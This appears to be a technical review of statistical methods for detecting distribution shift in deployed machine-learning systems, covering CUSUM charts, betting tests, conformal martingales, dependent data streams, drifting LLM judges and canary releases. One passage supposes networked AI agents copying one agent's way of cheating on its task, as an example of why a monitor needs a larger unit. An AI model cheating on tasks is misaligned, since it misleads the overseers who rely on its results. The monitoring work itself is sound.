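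The shortcut in the last row of the table is to raise an alarm when the verifier's probability of success falls below α. Sadhuka and colleagues show with an example that this can fail even if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of tasks a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Raising an alarm below 1% then stops every task in the first group, which contains about half of the tasks that would have succeeded.

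When M stops a task early, it also saves computation. On one set of mathematics problems, early stopping reduced the text the agent generated by 19%, but lowered the share of problems it solved from 58% to 50%.

### CUSUM within an episode

Earlier work on reinforcement learning agents combined a CUSUM chart with a threshold for whole episodes. DEXTER, Nasvytis and colleagues' detector for correlated noise, computes many features of the last 10 observations, including their autocorrelation. It then scores how easily random splits of the data separate this sequence from normal ones.

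A second version subtracts the normal average from these scores and feeds the results into a CUSUM chart. Nasvytis and colleagues run the chart on normal episodes, record the largest total in each, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these totals, aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes.

In the tests, the noise in each episode changed from independent to correlated at a random moment, while its size stayed the same. When this noise was added to the observations of a cart balancing a pole, the CUSUM version of DEXTER took 13 to 23 steps on average to raise an alarm. The leading earlier detector, with a CUSUM chart added, took 79 to 199 steps, counting a missed change as about 200. On a simulated robot arm, however, DEXTER nearly always missed one kind of correlated noise, with average times of 194 to 199 steps.

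Short detection times mean little without false-alarm rates, which the main results do not include. There is reason to expect a false-alarm rate above 1%, because the published algorithm restarts the total from zero during monitoring but not during calibration. Restarting can only make the total larger, so a threshold set from totals without restarts is too low. Computing the total the same way in both stages would fix this.

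### From alarms in single episodes to evidence of a shift

Alarms from single episodes can also feed a test across episodes. Suppose the operator has calibrated a band on all kinds of reference episodes, so that 5% of episodes trigger an alarm without a shift, and expects about 30% after one. The monitor can then place one bet per episode:

- An episode with an alarm multiplies wealth by 0.30/0.05 = 6.
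- An episode without one multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 = 0.737.

If the alarm rate is exactly 5%, each episode multiplies wealth by 1 on average. If a shift raises the rate to 30%, wealth grows from 1 to 100 in about 14 episodes.

This bet works even if every alarm stops the robot, since the operator still knows that an alarm was raised. But then nobody finds out whether the stopped runs would have succeeded, so the operator can't check from the monitor's records how many alarms were false.

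The weak point of this test is the 5% rate, which, as with any fixed reference set, is only an average over the sets that the operator might have collected. A particular band can have a higher rate. With a band from 19 independent episodes, the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. The chance that it exceeds 14.6% is about 5%, and at any such rate the bet gains in the long run even without a shift, so a false alarm is eventually certain. The overall false-alarm probability is therefore about 5% or more, although a threshold of 100 is meant to keep it to 1%.

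Sadhuka and colleagues allow for this error by choosing a threshold that keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below α with a stated confidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent calibration episodes instead of 19, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The remaining 5% risk that the rate is higher adds to the 1% risk from the betting test, as it does with the confidence band of Shaer and colleagues. To split a total risk of 1% equally between the two, an operator needs 104 calibration episodes, uses the largest maximum as the margin, and sets the wealth threshold to 200.

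If the robot always finishes its episodes, the operator does not need to know the alarm rate. Like a weighted sum of rewards, the largest deviation in each episode can serve as the score in a conformal test martingale, as long as the mean profile comes from a separate set of episodes.

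## What can be tested when a stream has no episodes?

Some streams have no episodes. A thermometer in a server room may send one reading a minute for years, each close to the one before. With no normal episodes to compare against, the operator first has to decide what distinguishes a shift from ordinary slow variation.

### Why stationarity is a poor definition of "no shift"

The textbook definition of "no shift" is that the stream is *stationary*, meaning its distribution is the same at every time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that this definition doesn't suit a single stream. Stationarity is a property of all the paths a process could have taken, and the operator sees only one.

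One of their examples is a process that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes sign once, at a time chosen uniformly over the record. At every moment the value is +1 with probability one half, so the process is stationary, yet every path has an obvious jump. If the starting probabilities are unequal, the process is no longer stationary, but each path still has one jump. A standard change-point detector located the jump to within two observations in both cases. Two classical tests of stationarity gave p-values that did not differ between the stationary and non-stationary processes.

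Another example is a sine wave with a random starting point. The process is stationary if the starting point can lie anywhere in the cycle, but not if a small part of the cycle is excluded. Two readings determine the starting point and therefore the whole path, so the excluded part makes no practical difference to someone watching one wave.

The difficulty disappears with many independent copies of the stream. Hinder and colleagues prove that if we observe each copy once, at a random time, the observations are independent and the usual definition of drift applies again. With a single copy, collecting more data helps less. Reading the thermometer every second adds little information, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical. Recording for longer adds more information, but the distribution may have changed in the meantime.

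### Shift as a change that the model cannot absorb

Hinder and colleagues propose defining drift as unexpected change, meaning change that a model "cannot cope with without retraining". They formalize this as *consistency*. The operator chooses a class of models, such as all daily temperature cycles of constant size and timing. A path is consistent with that class if cutting it into periods and fitting a separate model to each would not reduce the total error. A regular daily cycle is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if it starts to peak three hours later, because two models then fit better than one.

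With noisy data, separate models always fit slightly better than a single model, so a practical check has to allow for noise. Hinder and colleagues fit one model to the whole record, average its errors over k neighbouring observations and square the averages. Averaging divides the variance of independent noise by k but does not remove a lasting misfit.

They tested this on three kinds of artificial signal, with 1,000 runs per setting. Their method could detect a cycle that moved in time, which none of five existing methods could do. Their theorem assumes independent noise. In a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, averaging k neighbours leaves a variance of about 19/k, compared with 1/k for independent noise, so slow noise could easily be mistaken for a misfit. The method also examines a finished record and sets no limit on false alarms. The authors say it is still unclear how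 much the gap between stationarity and drift matters.

Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, argues that drift creates dependence. If nobody knows when a change will come, an observation from the new distribution makes it likely that the next one will come from there too. This argument assumes that the time of the change is random, since observations on both sides of a change with a fixed date can be independent. Read also sees no technical difference between a state and a drift. People usually call the weather a state because they want to model it, and a failing sensor a drift because they want to adapt to it.

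### Why every test needs a limit on dependence

The jumping process also shows that no test can treat every stationary stream as normal and still reliably detect a permanent jump. Suppose a stream alternates between two levels, staying at each for as long as the operator's record lasts, and the record begins at a random point in the cycle. The stream is stationary, and every record contains exactly one jump. A test that raises a false alarm on at most 1% of records from any stationary stream therefore raises an alarm on at most 1% of these records. Now suppose a different stream jumps once, permanently, between the same two levels, and the jump is equally likely to come at any time in the record and in either direction. Its records have the same distribution as those of the alternating stream, so the test misses at least 99% of the permanent jumps.

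The operator therefore has to rule out some slow variation in advance, by assuming either a model of the dependence or a limit on how far it reaches. Four kinds of test do this in different ways:

| Test | Assumption about dependence | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors | A known time-series model describes it | The same as for independent data |
| Bets on conditional probabilities | Some member of a stated family of models describes it | Exact for every member of the family |
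| Gaps or blocks | It ends after a known number of steps | Exact, or approximate if dependence only fades |
| Long-run variance | It fades fast enough for long sums to be nearly normal | Approximate, after a long start-up period |

### Charting forecast errors

In 1988 Alwan and Roberts proposed charting the errors of a time-series model instead of the observations. Wardell, in *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, worked out how long such a chart takes to signal a change in the mean. The procedure has four steps:

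1. Fit a time-series model to reference data.
2. Forecast each new observation from the earlier ones.
3. Subtract the forecast from the observation.
4. Feed the resulting errors into an ordinary control chart or betting test.

If the model is right, the errors are independent and the usual guarantees apply, even though the observations are strongly correlated.

Suppose the server room averages 22 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the readings follow an autoregression with coefficient 0.9. After a reading of 23.5, the forecast is 22 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 23.35 degrees. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 degrees.

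Suppose someone knocks the thermometer, and it reads 1 degree too high from then on. The first forecast error shifts by the full degree, which is 2.3 times the error's standard deviation. Each later forecast already includes 0.9 degrees of the fault, so each later error shifts by only 0.1 degrees, or 0.23 standard deviations.

A chart with limits at 3 standard deviations has a 24% chance of raising an alarm at the first error. If it doesn't, the chance at each later error is only about 1 in 290, compared with 1 in 370 when nothing is wrong. A CUSUM chart does better because it adds up the small deviations. With ideal stakes, the logarithm of the evidence grows by 2.6 at the first error and by 0.026 at each later one. Reaching a threshold of 100,000 then takes about 340 readings, compared with 23 for independent readings with the same shift.

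Most of this delay is unavoidable because, apart from the first error, the correlated readings contain less evidence about the mean. An independent reading would add 0.5 to the logarithm, 19 times the 0.026 that a correlated reading adds. Dividing the number of readings by 19 also gives this stream's effective sample size.

Some faults build up gradually. If the cooling system weakens and adds 0.1 degrees every minute, the room warms towards 23 degrees over about half an hour, and every forecast error, including the first, shifts by 0.1 degrees. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show that the likelihood ratio for such a fault is the same as for independent data with a constant shift. The standard optimality results for CUSUM therefore apply to the forecast errors. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation*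 points out that in many industrial processes a disturbance is subject to the same inertia as the ordinary variation. A chart of the raw observations can then work well too, depending on the time-series model and the size of the disturbance.

Forecast errors can also reveal a change in the correlation. We can estimate the detection delay from Polunchenko and Raghavan's likelihood ratio, assuming an average run length of 100,000 and no change in the random noise. A fall in the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.5 takes about 108 observations to detect, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 takes only about 27. The rise is detected sooner because strongly correlated readings wander further from their mean, and the two models' forecasts differ most when the last reading was far from the mean.

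The chart depends on an accurate fitted model. If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the operator uses 0.8, the forecast errors are still correlated, and a long sum of them has 3.8 times the variance the chart is designed for. With only 100 reference readings, the estimated coefficient averages about 0.86 and a value as low as 0.8 is not unusual, so a chart built on so few readings can raise many false alarms.

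### Betting on conditional probabilities

A betting test can avoid relying on one fitted model by testing a whole family of models. In an appendix to their July 2026 paper on e-detectors, Saha and Ramdas test the family of two-state Markov chains, which could describe the stream of dark and bright images. Each chain has two parameters, the probability p of a bright image after a dark one and the probability q of a bright image after a bright one.

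For each candidate pair (p, q), a bettor predicts the next image from the transitions seen so far. When the image appears, the bettor multiplies its wealth by the probability it gave that image, divided by the candidate's probability for it. To calculate the probability that a bright image follows another bright one, the bettor adds one half to the number of times this has happened, then divides by one more than the number of transitions from bright.

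Suppose the candidate is p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and 5 of the last 9 transitions from bright led to another bright image. The bettor's probability is 5.5/10 = 0.55. After a bright image, another bright one multiplies wealth by 0.55/0.9 = 0.61, and a dark one multiplies it by 0.45/0.1 = 4.5. If the candidate is true, the average factor is

0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 1.

As in the general method of Saha and Ramdas, the detector starts a new bet at every image, adds up the wealth for each candidate and waits for the smallest sum to reach A. The proof of the guarantee has three steps:

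1. If one chain generates the whole stream, every bet against that chain is fair given all the earlier images.
2. Whenever the operator stops, the expected sum of those bets is therefore at most the expected number of images so far.
3. The smallest sum over all candidates cannot exceed the sum for the true chain.

None of these steps assumes independence. The 30 guesses from one taxi run failed because each was fair on average but not once the earlier guesses were known. Here the candidate's probabilities account for the dependence, so each bet is fair whatever came before.

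The usual e-detector limits on the average run length and on early false alarms therefore apply. In this version, Saha and Ramdas also keep half of each bet's starting money in cash. The sum after t images is then at least t/2, so it reaches the alarm threshold A by image 2A even if nothing changes. A second version, with divided accounts, bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The detector can find faults that are invisible in single images. Suppose the share of matching neighbours falls from 90% to 50% while half the images stay bright. In the long run, each image adds about 0.51 to the logarithm of wealth, so with A = 100,000 the delay is about 23 images, plus a few more while the bettor's estimates adjust to the new probabilities. This estimate assumes a long stretch of normal images before the change, because after a short one a single compromise candidate could fit both parts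 of the stream.

If the stream doesn't follow any chain in the family, the guarantee no longer holds. The harm depends on how the stream differs from those chains. For example, if each image depends on the last two images instead of one, the bets are no longer exactly fair, but this bettor uses only the last image, so it cannot systematically exploit the extra dependence.

Slow changes in conditions are more dangerous because they can cause false alarms. Suppose neighbouring images match 90% of the time in calm weather and 60% in windy weather, and each spell lasts for thousands of images. When the first calm spell ends, wealth against the calm-weather chain starts to grow, and the detector raises an alarm after about 40 images. The alarm is correct in that no single chain fits the stream, but an operator who regards wind as normal would consider it false. To avoid it, the family would have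 to include chains that depend on the weather.

Mousavi and Reynolds used the same conditional probabilities in a CUSUM chart for defective items. They assume that the operator knows the normal defect rate and the correlation, and that a fault changes only the defect rate. In a chart designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring items, a defect after a good item adds 0.92 to the total. A defect after another defect adds only 0.015, because defects normally cluster in this process. A chart that ignores the correlation adds 0.92 in both cases. Mousavi and Reynolds found that their chart performed better overall than the others they considered. They also note that adjusting only the limits of a standard chart makes it slower to detect a change.

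A test does not always need a full probability model. Saha and Ramdas prove that for observations between 0 and 1, a bet on the mean is fair whenever the expected value of the next observation, given all the earlier ones, is a constant θ. The observations can otherwise depend on each other in any way. An operator could therefore rescale bounded forecast errors to between 0 and 1 and bet on their mean. The errors need not be normal or have constant variance, but the forecasts must be unbiased after every possible history.

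### Leaving gaps or cutting blocks

If observations more than m steps apart are independent and m is known, a monitor can avoid the dependence by keeping only every (m + 1)th observation. If the stream is also stationary, the observations it keeps are independent draws from one distribution, so a conformal test martingale has its usual exact guarantee.

In many streams dependence fades without ever ending. In an autoregression with coefficient 0.9, the correlation between readings first drops below 0.01 at a distance of 44 steps. The guarantee is then only approximate. One way to judge the error is to ask how long a bettor who knew the exact correlation would need to multiply their wealth by 100 without a shift. For normally distributed readings, the answer is:

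| Distance between kept readings | Correlation | Kept readings needed | Steps of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 71 | 710 |
| 22 | 0.098 | 945 | 21,000 |
| 44 | 0.0097 | 98,000 | 4.3 million |

The dependence that remains between readings 44 steps apart is harmless for most purposes. But the calculation assumes that the readings are normally distributed. In other streams, distant observations can be uncorrelated and still dependent, for example if calm and turbulent periods alternate but have the same mean.

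Skipping readings delays detection. If the shift is one standard deviation and the bettor knows its size, multiplying wealth by 100 takes about nine kept readings, or roughly 400 steps. Betting on every forecast error would take at most about 175 steps.

The monitor could also run a separate test on each of the 44 interleaved series. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 1%, each test would need a threshold of 4,400 instead of 100. Averaging the wealth of the 44 tests would not guarantee that probability, because each bet is fair only given the past of its own series, but the time of the alarm would depend on all the series.

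Dividing the stream into *blocks* wastes less data. The monitor could treat 400 successive readings as an artificial episode, discard the next 44 and start again. This would use 90% of the readings, and the methods for whole episodes would apply to the blocks. A block's mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.22 degrees, so a 1-degree shift moves it by 4.6 standard deviations. However, the monitor can bet only once every 444 minutes, and a rank-based test needs several shifted blocks before it can raise an alarm.

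When a stream has a daily cycle, whole days make better blocks because each contains one full cycle. A gap doesn't remove the cycle, since noon today resembles noon next month.

Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, use gaps to estimate when a change happened. Their method, CONCH, is offline, so it needs a finished record. It also assumes that the record contains a change, so it can't replace an alarm. After an alarm, it could help an operator decide which data to use for retraining.

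CONCH tests each time t as a possible time of the change. It shuffles the observations up to t and those after t separately, then compares a score for the real order with the scores for the shuffled orders. If t is the true time of the change and the observations on each side are exchangeable, the real order's score should be typical of the shuffled scores. The times that pass this test form a confidence set for the time of the change.

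The version for dependent data, CONCH-DEP, first thins the record. For each t it keeps observation t and every (m + 1)th one before it, and observation t + 1 and every (m + 1)th one after it. The confidence set then contains the true time with at least the stated probability if three conditions hold:

- observations more than m steps apart are independent;
- the stream is stationary on each side of the change;
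- the two sides are independent of each other.

Hore and Ramdas tried this on simulated records of 500 observations with a change after the 200th. When dependence ended at a known lag, as the theorem requires, the confidence sets lay between 169 and 227 with one score and between 180 and 215 with another.

They also tried an autoregression with coefficient 0.5, which the theorem does not cover. They set m to 3, so neighbouring kept observations still had a correlation of about 0.06. The sets lay between 160 and 220 and between 180 and 220. This is encouraging, but they do not report how often such sets contain the true time over many simulated records, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the stated probability still holds.

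### Using the long-run variance

The last approach uses every observation and needs no detailed model. If dependence fades fast enough, a long sum of observations behaves much like a sum of independent normal ones whose variance is the *long-run variance* V, which is 19 for the server room. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a target mean μ and estimate V from reference data.
2. Wait until a fixed number of observations have arrived.
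3. After each further observation, compute S, the sum of all n differences from μ so far.
4. Raise an alarm when E reaches 100, where

E = √(φ/(φ + n)) × exp(S² / (2V(n + φ))).

The operator chooses φ in advance and does not need to know the size or direction of the shift, though larger values of φ suit smaller shifts. If S were exactly a normal random walk with variance V per step, E would be a test martingale and would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 without a shift. With φ = 100 and a shift of 1 degree from the start, E typically reaches 100 after about 270 readings.

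The waiting period matters because a sum of a few observations can be far from normally distributed. The guarantee holds only in the limit as the waiting period grows, as with Lindon's cluster-robust test. Lindon credits Waudby-Smith and colleagues (2024) with the general approach and cites Bibaut and colleagues (2024), who cover delayed starts in some settings with dependent observations.

The test also depends heavily on the estimate of V. Batches of 30 readings would give an estimate of about 13.3 for the server room instead of 19. Ville's inequality would then guarantee only that the false-alarm probability over the first 10,000 readings is at most about 8%. The problem is worse when the reference data contain little of the stream's slow variation, as Prati and de Faria found when they estimated their divisor from a short warm-up period.

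## How should a deployed system be monitored?

The operator first decides what to treat as one unit, the amount of data on which the monitor places a single bet. The best choice is usually the smallest unit for which the order of the units plausibly doesn't matter. Correlation causes false alarms again if the unit is smaller than this, while a larger unit delays detection, because with the stakes Luo and colleagues use, an alarm takes at least 13 units, whether those are taxi runs or weeks.

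### When episodes resemble one another

Drawing one image per run removes the correlation within runs but not the correlation between them. Suppose an aircraft makes 20 taxi runs a day, and the weather is constant within each day and determines how dark the images are. The monitor draws one image from each run and pairs it with an image from an unused reference run. Each reference run comes from a different past day. The classifier always picks the darker image as the newer one. Without a shift, today is equally likely to have any rank in darkness among the 21 days, so every count of correct guesses from 0 to 20 is equally likely. A count of 18 or more leaves wealth above 100, so the probability of a false alarm on the first day is at least 3/21, or 14%.

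The monitor can avoid this problem by betting once a day. It can either draw one run from each day or pair each new day with an unused reference day and average the factors from all 20 pairs of runs. Both methods work for the same reasons as they did within a single run, but an alarm now takes at least 13 days.

Other kinds of episode have their own links:

| Episode | What can link episodes | Larger unit |
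|---|---|---|
| Robot run | Weather, a shared operator | Day, or one operator's shift |
| Patient stay | Readmission, an outbreak on the ward | Patient, or week |
| User session | The same person returning | User |
| Agent task | A shared codebase or customer | Project or customer |

Wear is harder to deal with, because grouping the data into larger units never makes those units exchangeable. A robot's joints only get looser, so later weeks always differ from earlier ones. If the operator regards some wear as normal, they should compare each new run with a reference run that came a similar number of runs after a service. A software release changes every later run at once, on a date the operator already knows, so it requires new reference episodes or a trial that runs both versions side by side.

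Measuring the same users repeatedly can raise the false-positive rate even in tests that allow for continual checking. Ankargren, Frånberg and Schultzberg (2023) describe this problem at the music service Spotify in *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*. Suppose a user plays 15, 10 and 12 minutes of music on three successive days. The user's average moves from 15 to 12.5 to 12.3, so each later analysis revises a value that the test has already counted. In their simulations, a standard sequential test that treated all measurements as independent had the right false-positive rate when a user's measurements were uncorrelated, but too high a rate when they followed an autoregression with coefficient 0.5. A safe option is to give each user one fixed value, such as the total for the first seven days, and to count the user only when that week is over. This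 delays each user's inclusion by a week and discards all their later data. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* explains that a test that keeps the repeated measurements has to account for the covariance they create between successive analyses.

Some observations are correlated in two ways at once. For example, a chatbot's conversations are correlated within a user, because people return on many days, and within a day, because everyone shares the same news. The monitor could sample one conversation a day and skip any user it has already sampled. This works if there are far more users than samples. Otherwise the monitor samples the heaviest users early and occasional users later, and that trend can look like a shift.

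Sites are useful units when a model is deployed to many of them in turn, such as a diagnostic tool introduced at 200 clinics. A hospital group with ten sites could place only ten bets, one per site, which is too few for an alarm. It would do better with a separate monitor for each site, using reference episodes from that site.

Testing in larger units can greatly delay an alarm. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation of a software library for evaluating AI systems, describes a test that updates once per batch, for instance once a week, from the error rate in a labelled sample. Correlation within a week does not bias that week's estimate. But if the error rate is 20% every week and the operator tolerates 10%, the published formula with a 5% limit on false alarms gives an alarm after about 46 weeks, even if the weekly figures never vary. Daily batches would cut this to about 46 days,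 if successive days are close to independent.

Monitoring AI agents that interact may require an even larger unit. Suppose the agents in a network can see one another's work, and dozens of them copy one agent's way of cheating on its task. A monitor that treats each agent's task as a separate episode would count the copied behavior as dozens of independent signs of a shift. The unit should instead be the whole network, scored by the share of its agents that cheat. If networks share files or memory, the unit should be larger than a single network.

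### Daily, weekly and yearly cycles

Many conditions change in a regular, harmless cycle. If the reference episodes lack part of the cycle, the monitor will tend to raise an alarm whenever that part recurs. The length of a cycle isn't always obvious beforehand. In the electricity data of *The Premise Is the Problem*, the correlation between a monitor's scores fell as the time between them grew, but rose again at 168 hours, or one week. If the reference episodes came only from weekdays, every weekend would look like a shift.

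If the unit is shorter than the cycle, the test can raise a false alarm even when the references cover the whole cycle. Suppose the references come from all hours of the day, monitoring begins in the morning, and images from every morning are brighter than 80% of the references. A classifier that picks the brighter image as newer is then right 80% of the time, and the test typically raises an alarm after about 26 runs, even though nothing has shifted.

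The operator can treat each whole day as one unit, or match each new run with an unused reference run from the same hour. Matching requires exchangeability only among runs from the same hour, and the monitor can still bet after every run. Matching for a yearly cycle requires at least a year of past data. The operator can instead use a test that tolerates some change. *WATCH* proposes weighted conformal test martingales that adapt to mild changes in a model's inputs, but such a test may also adapt to the early stages of a real fault.

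### Separate monitors for inputs and outputs

An alarm doesn't show what has changed. To find the cause, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run several recency-prediction monitors at once. On the simulated runway, one monitor compares the system's inputs, which are camera images. Another compares its outputs, which are estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A damaged camera should change the images but not the aircraft's path, while a new airport with a wider runway should change both.

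The experiments simulated sensor damage by degrading the images a little more at every step, and represented a new environment with 200 taxi runs at a different airport. The table gives the mean number of steps to an alarm in 100 trials.

| | Recency monitors | Conformal test martingales |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor damage | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |

Neither method raised a false alarm. Without a repair, the aircraft would have left the runway after about 105 steps in the first case and 85 in the second, so on average both methods gave enough warning.

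Each taxi run contributes one random image, which avoids the correlation within runs. There was little correlation between runs, because the simulator produced them separately. The runs all took place between 8 and 10 am, so a monitor that uses them as references could well treat an ordinary afternoon as a shift. In a further test on the floating robot, the conformal method took 58.3 steps on average to detect a new starting position, compared with 18.2 for the recency monitor. Hindy and colleagues had recorded only 30 episodes from that position, so some episodes must have supplied more than one observation, and the guarantee doesn't strictly cover that test.

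The diagnosis depends on which monitor raises its alarm first. Sensor damage set off the image monitor after 15.5 steps on average and the output monitor after 26.2. The new airport set off the output monitor first, after 16.4 steps, and the image monitor after 22.7. The first alarm gave the correct diagnosis in every trial of these two shifts. A third monitor, for brightness, raised the first alarm in 89% of the trials with darker images. No theorem guarantees the order of the alarms, and if two faults occur together, the first alarm points to only one of them.

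Correct diagnosis matters because different causes of shift need different remedies. Hindy and colleagues replaced the sensor when it was damaged, and retrained the model with extra weight on recent images when the airport changed. The table gives the mean squared error of the model's estimates after each response. The error before the shift was 0.17.

| | No response | Ordinary retraining | The other fault's remedy | Correct remedy |
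|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor damage | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

They also compared monitoring with scheduled maintenance over simulated lifetimes of 1,000 steps, with a shift every 100 steps on average. The monitored aircraft never crashed. Carrying out every remedy once per 100 steps led to 5.6 crashes on average, and doing so every 50 steps still led to 3.8, although it gave a lower average error than monitoring.

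Each monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the chance that at least one does is at most 2% with two monitors and 3% with three. This bound holds however correlated the monitors are, though Hindy and colleagues leave combining correlated monitors to future work. To keep the total chance to at most 1%, the operator can raise each monitor's threshold to 200 if there are two or 300 if there are three. With a perfect classifier, an alarm then takes 14 runs with two monitors or 16 with three, instead of 13.

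An operator running hundreds of monitors needs a different target for false alarms. Monitors that use restarting rules such as CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so if nothing has changed and the operator stops at the first alarm, every reported alarm is false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, therefore let the permitted share of false alarms grow with the expected monitoring time. To keep that share to at most 10% over an expected 1,000 episodes, the operator sets a rate of 0.0001 per episode. With 100 monitors, a single high statistic must then reach 1,000,000 before the operator reports it, but if ten are high together, each needs to reach only 100,000. This rule, adapted from e-BH, allows dependence between the streams, provided that each statistic remains valid for an observer who sees all the streams.

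### Has the product changed, or the judge?

Many companies have a language model score the output of their AI products, and they investigate when the average score falls. But the scoring model, or *judge*, can also change, for instance when its provider releases a new version, so a lower score may mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the product from changes in the judge by using *anchors*, a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already scored. Once every five items, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones means that the judge has changed. One betting test monitors the product's scores and another monitors this gap. Each has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm,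 so the chance that at least one does is at most 20%. When both raise an alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge, unless the product's alarm came first by more than a set number of items.

Li tested the method on answers to user requests and on summaries, with 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition and a change after item 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. The median delay was about 500 items or more, because the new judge was only slightly more lenient. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the product's scores. With a margin of 300 items, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams the product had also got worse, but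 the method is designed not to report this until someone has dealt with the judge.

The anchors need a large enough share of the budget. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the method attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product, because the test on the product's scores reached its threshold first.

Li also ran a rolling z-test, described as the industry's default practice, on the same anchor scores. After every new score, the test compares the recent gap with the original one at the 5% level. It raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free answer streams and 67% of drift-free summary streams, compared with 3% for the betting test. These false alarms come from repeated testing rather than correlation, because the anchors are independent random draws.

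The test treats each scored item as one unit. Drawing anchors at random keeps the bets on the gap fair, even though the test reuses the same 200. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over those 200 anchors, so it has none of the sampling error that a fixed reference set usually brings. This is strictly true only if the judge always gives the same answer the same score. If its scores vary, the operator should score each anchor several times to set the baseline.

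The test on the product's scores has weaker protection. Li assembled the streams from existing datasets, so neighbouring items had no particular connection. In a real product, successive messages in one conversation resemble each other. The method allows for this only through a slack of 0.05 in the score. Scoring one message per conversation, or per user, would be safer.

### Software releases at Netflix

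Netflix first tries a new version of its app in a *canary test*, giving it to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the current version. The two groups use the service at the same time, so a busy evening affects both, and the operator doesn't need reference episodes from the past.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes an anytime-valid test for this comparison. One of the measurements it uses is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. For every possible delay, the test estimates the share of measurements below it in each group and puts a confidence band around the estimates. It raises an alarm when the two bands do not overlap at some delay. The bands are valid at all times simultaneously, so engineers can check them after every measurement. With a 1% limit on false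 alarms and 1,000 measurements per group, each band extends 9.4 percentage points to either side of the estimate, so the estimated shares must differ by about 19 points at some delay to raise an alarm. With 10,000 measurements per group, each band extends 3.0 points to either side, and the required difference falls to about 6 points.

In one release, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on some devices. Lindon and colleagues say the earlier approach, which used one-off tests, would have taken 30 minutes or longer. They had also seen developers repeat those tests in the hope of an early answer. When they simulated this on 100 streams with no real difference, two standard tests gave 64 and 57 false positives, and the new test gave none.

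The simulated measurements were independent, but real measurements from the same user or device may not be. The operator randomly assigns whole users or devices to a version, and *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) names the device as the experimental unit in such tests. The bands, however, treat every measurement as independent. If 1,000 devices per group each supplied ten identical delays, the test would use a half-width of 0.030 when the correct value is 0.094. Few people start several videos within a minute, so the error is probably small in tests as short as these. It could be serious in a test that runs for days, and the operator should then use one value per device or a cluster-based test.

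For counts of events, such as successful starts, the test assumes that the gaps between events are independent draws from one distribution. Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably fails in long tests because usage changes over the day. They consider the effect on false alarms unclear, since the same changes affect both groups. They also suggest comparing each group's share of the events, which remains valid when the overall rate varies. But a single device stuck in an error loop can still add hundreds of events to one group.

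In a later article, Lindon writes that a canary test may track hundreds of measures and recommends e-BH to limit false discoveries among them. e-BH allows any dependence between the measures, but each measure still needs its own valid test, so it doesn't solve the problem of repeated measurements from one device. Lindon also proposes canary tests as a check on AI coding agents, which could change the code, run a test and use the result to plan the next change. A false alarm would then mislead the agent's later work as well as delay a release.

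### A check before deployment

A proof applies to a deployed monitor only if the data and the code meet its assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a conformal monitor to a program that corrects forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use. The monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent artificial scores, but in all 135 runs on real records with no added faults. Some of those 135 alarms may have been correct, because Han and Qu do not claim that the records were free of drift. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

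*The Premise Is the Problem* traces part of the problem to overlapping forecasts. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so two successive forecasts are scored against 95 of the same values. In simulations without a shift, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. On real records, keeping only every 96th score cut the share of replays with an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%.

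Each alarm also triggered an automatic adjustment of the forecasting program, and these adjustments did damage. During one disturbance in the weather record, repeated adjustments made the error 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. An operator should therefore test the automatic response together with the monitor.

A replay of past episodes without a known shift can reveal such problems in advance:

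1. Run the episodes through the complete system in their true order, including any model updates and automatic responses. Record every alarm and the highest wealth.
2. Shuffle all the episodes, including those that serve as references, but keep each episode intact. Replay them, and repeat this with 1,000 different shuffles.
3. Count the shuffled replays that raise an alarm. With a 1% guarantee, there should be about 10 at most.
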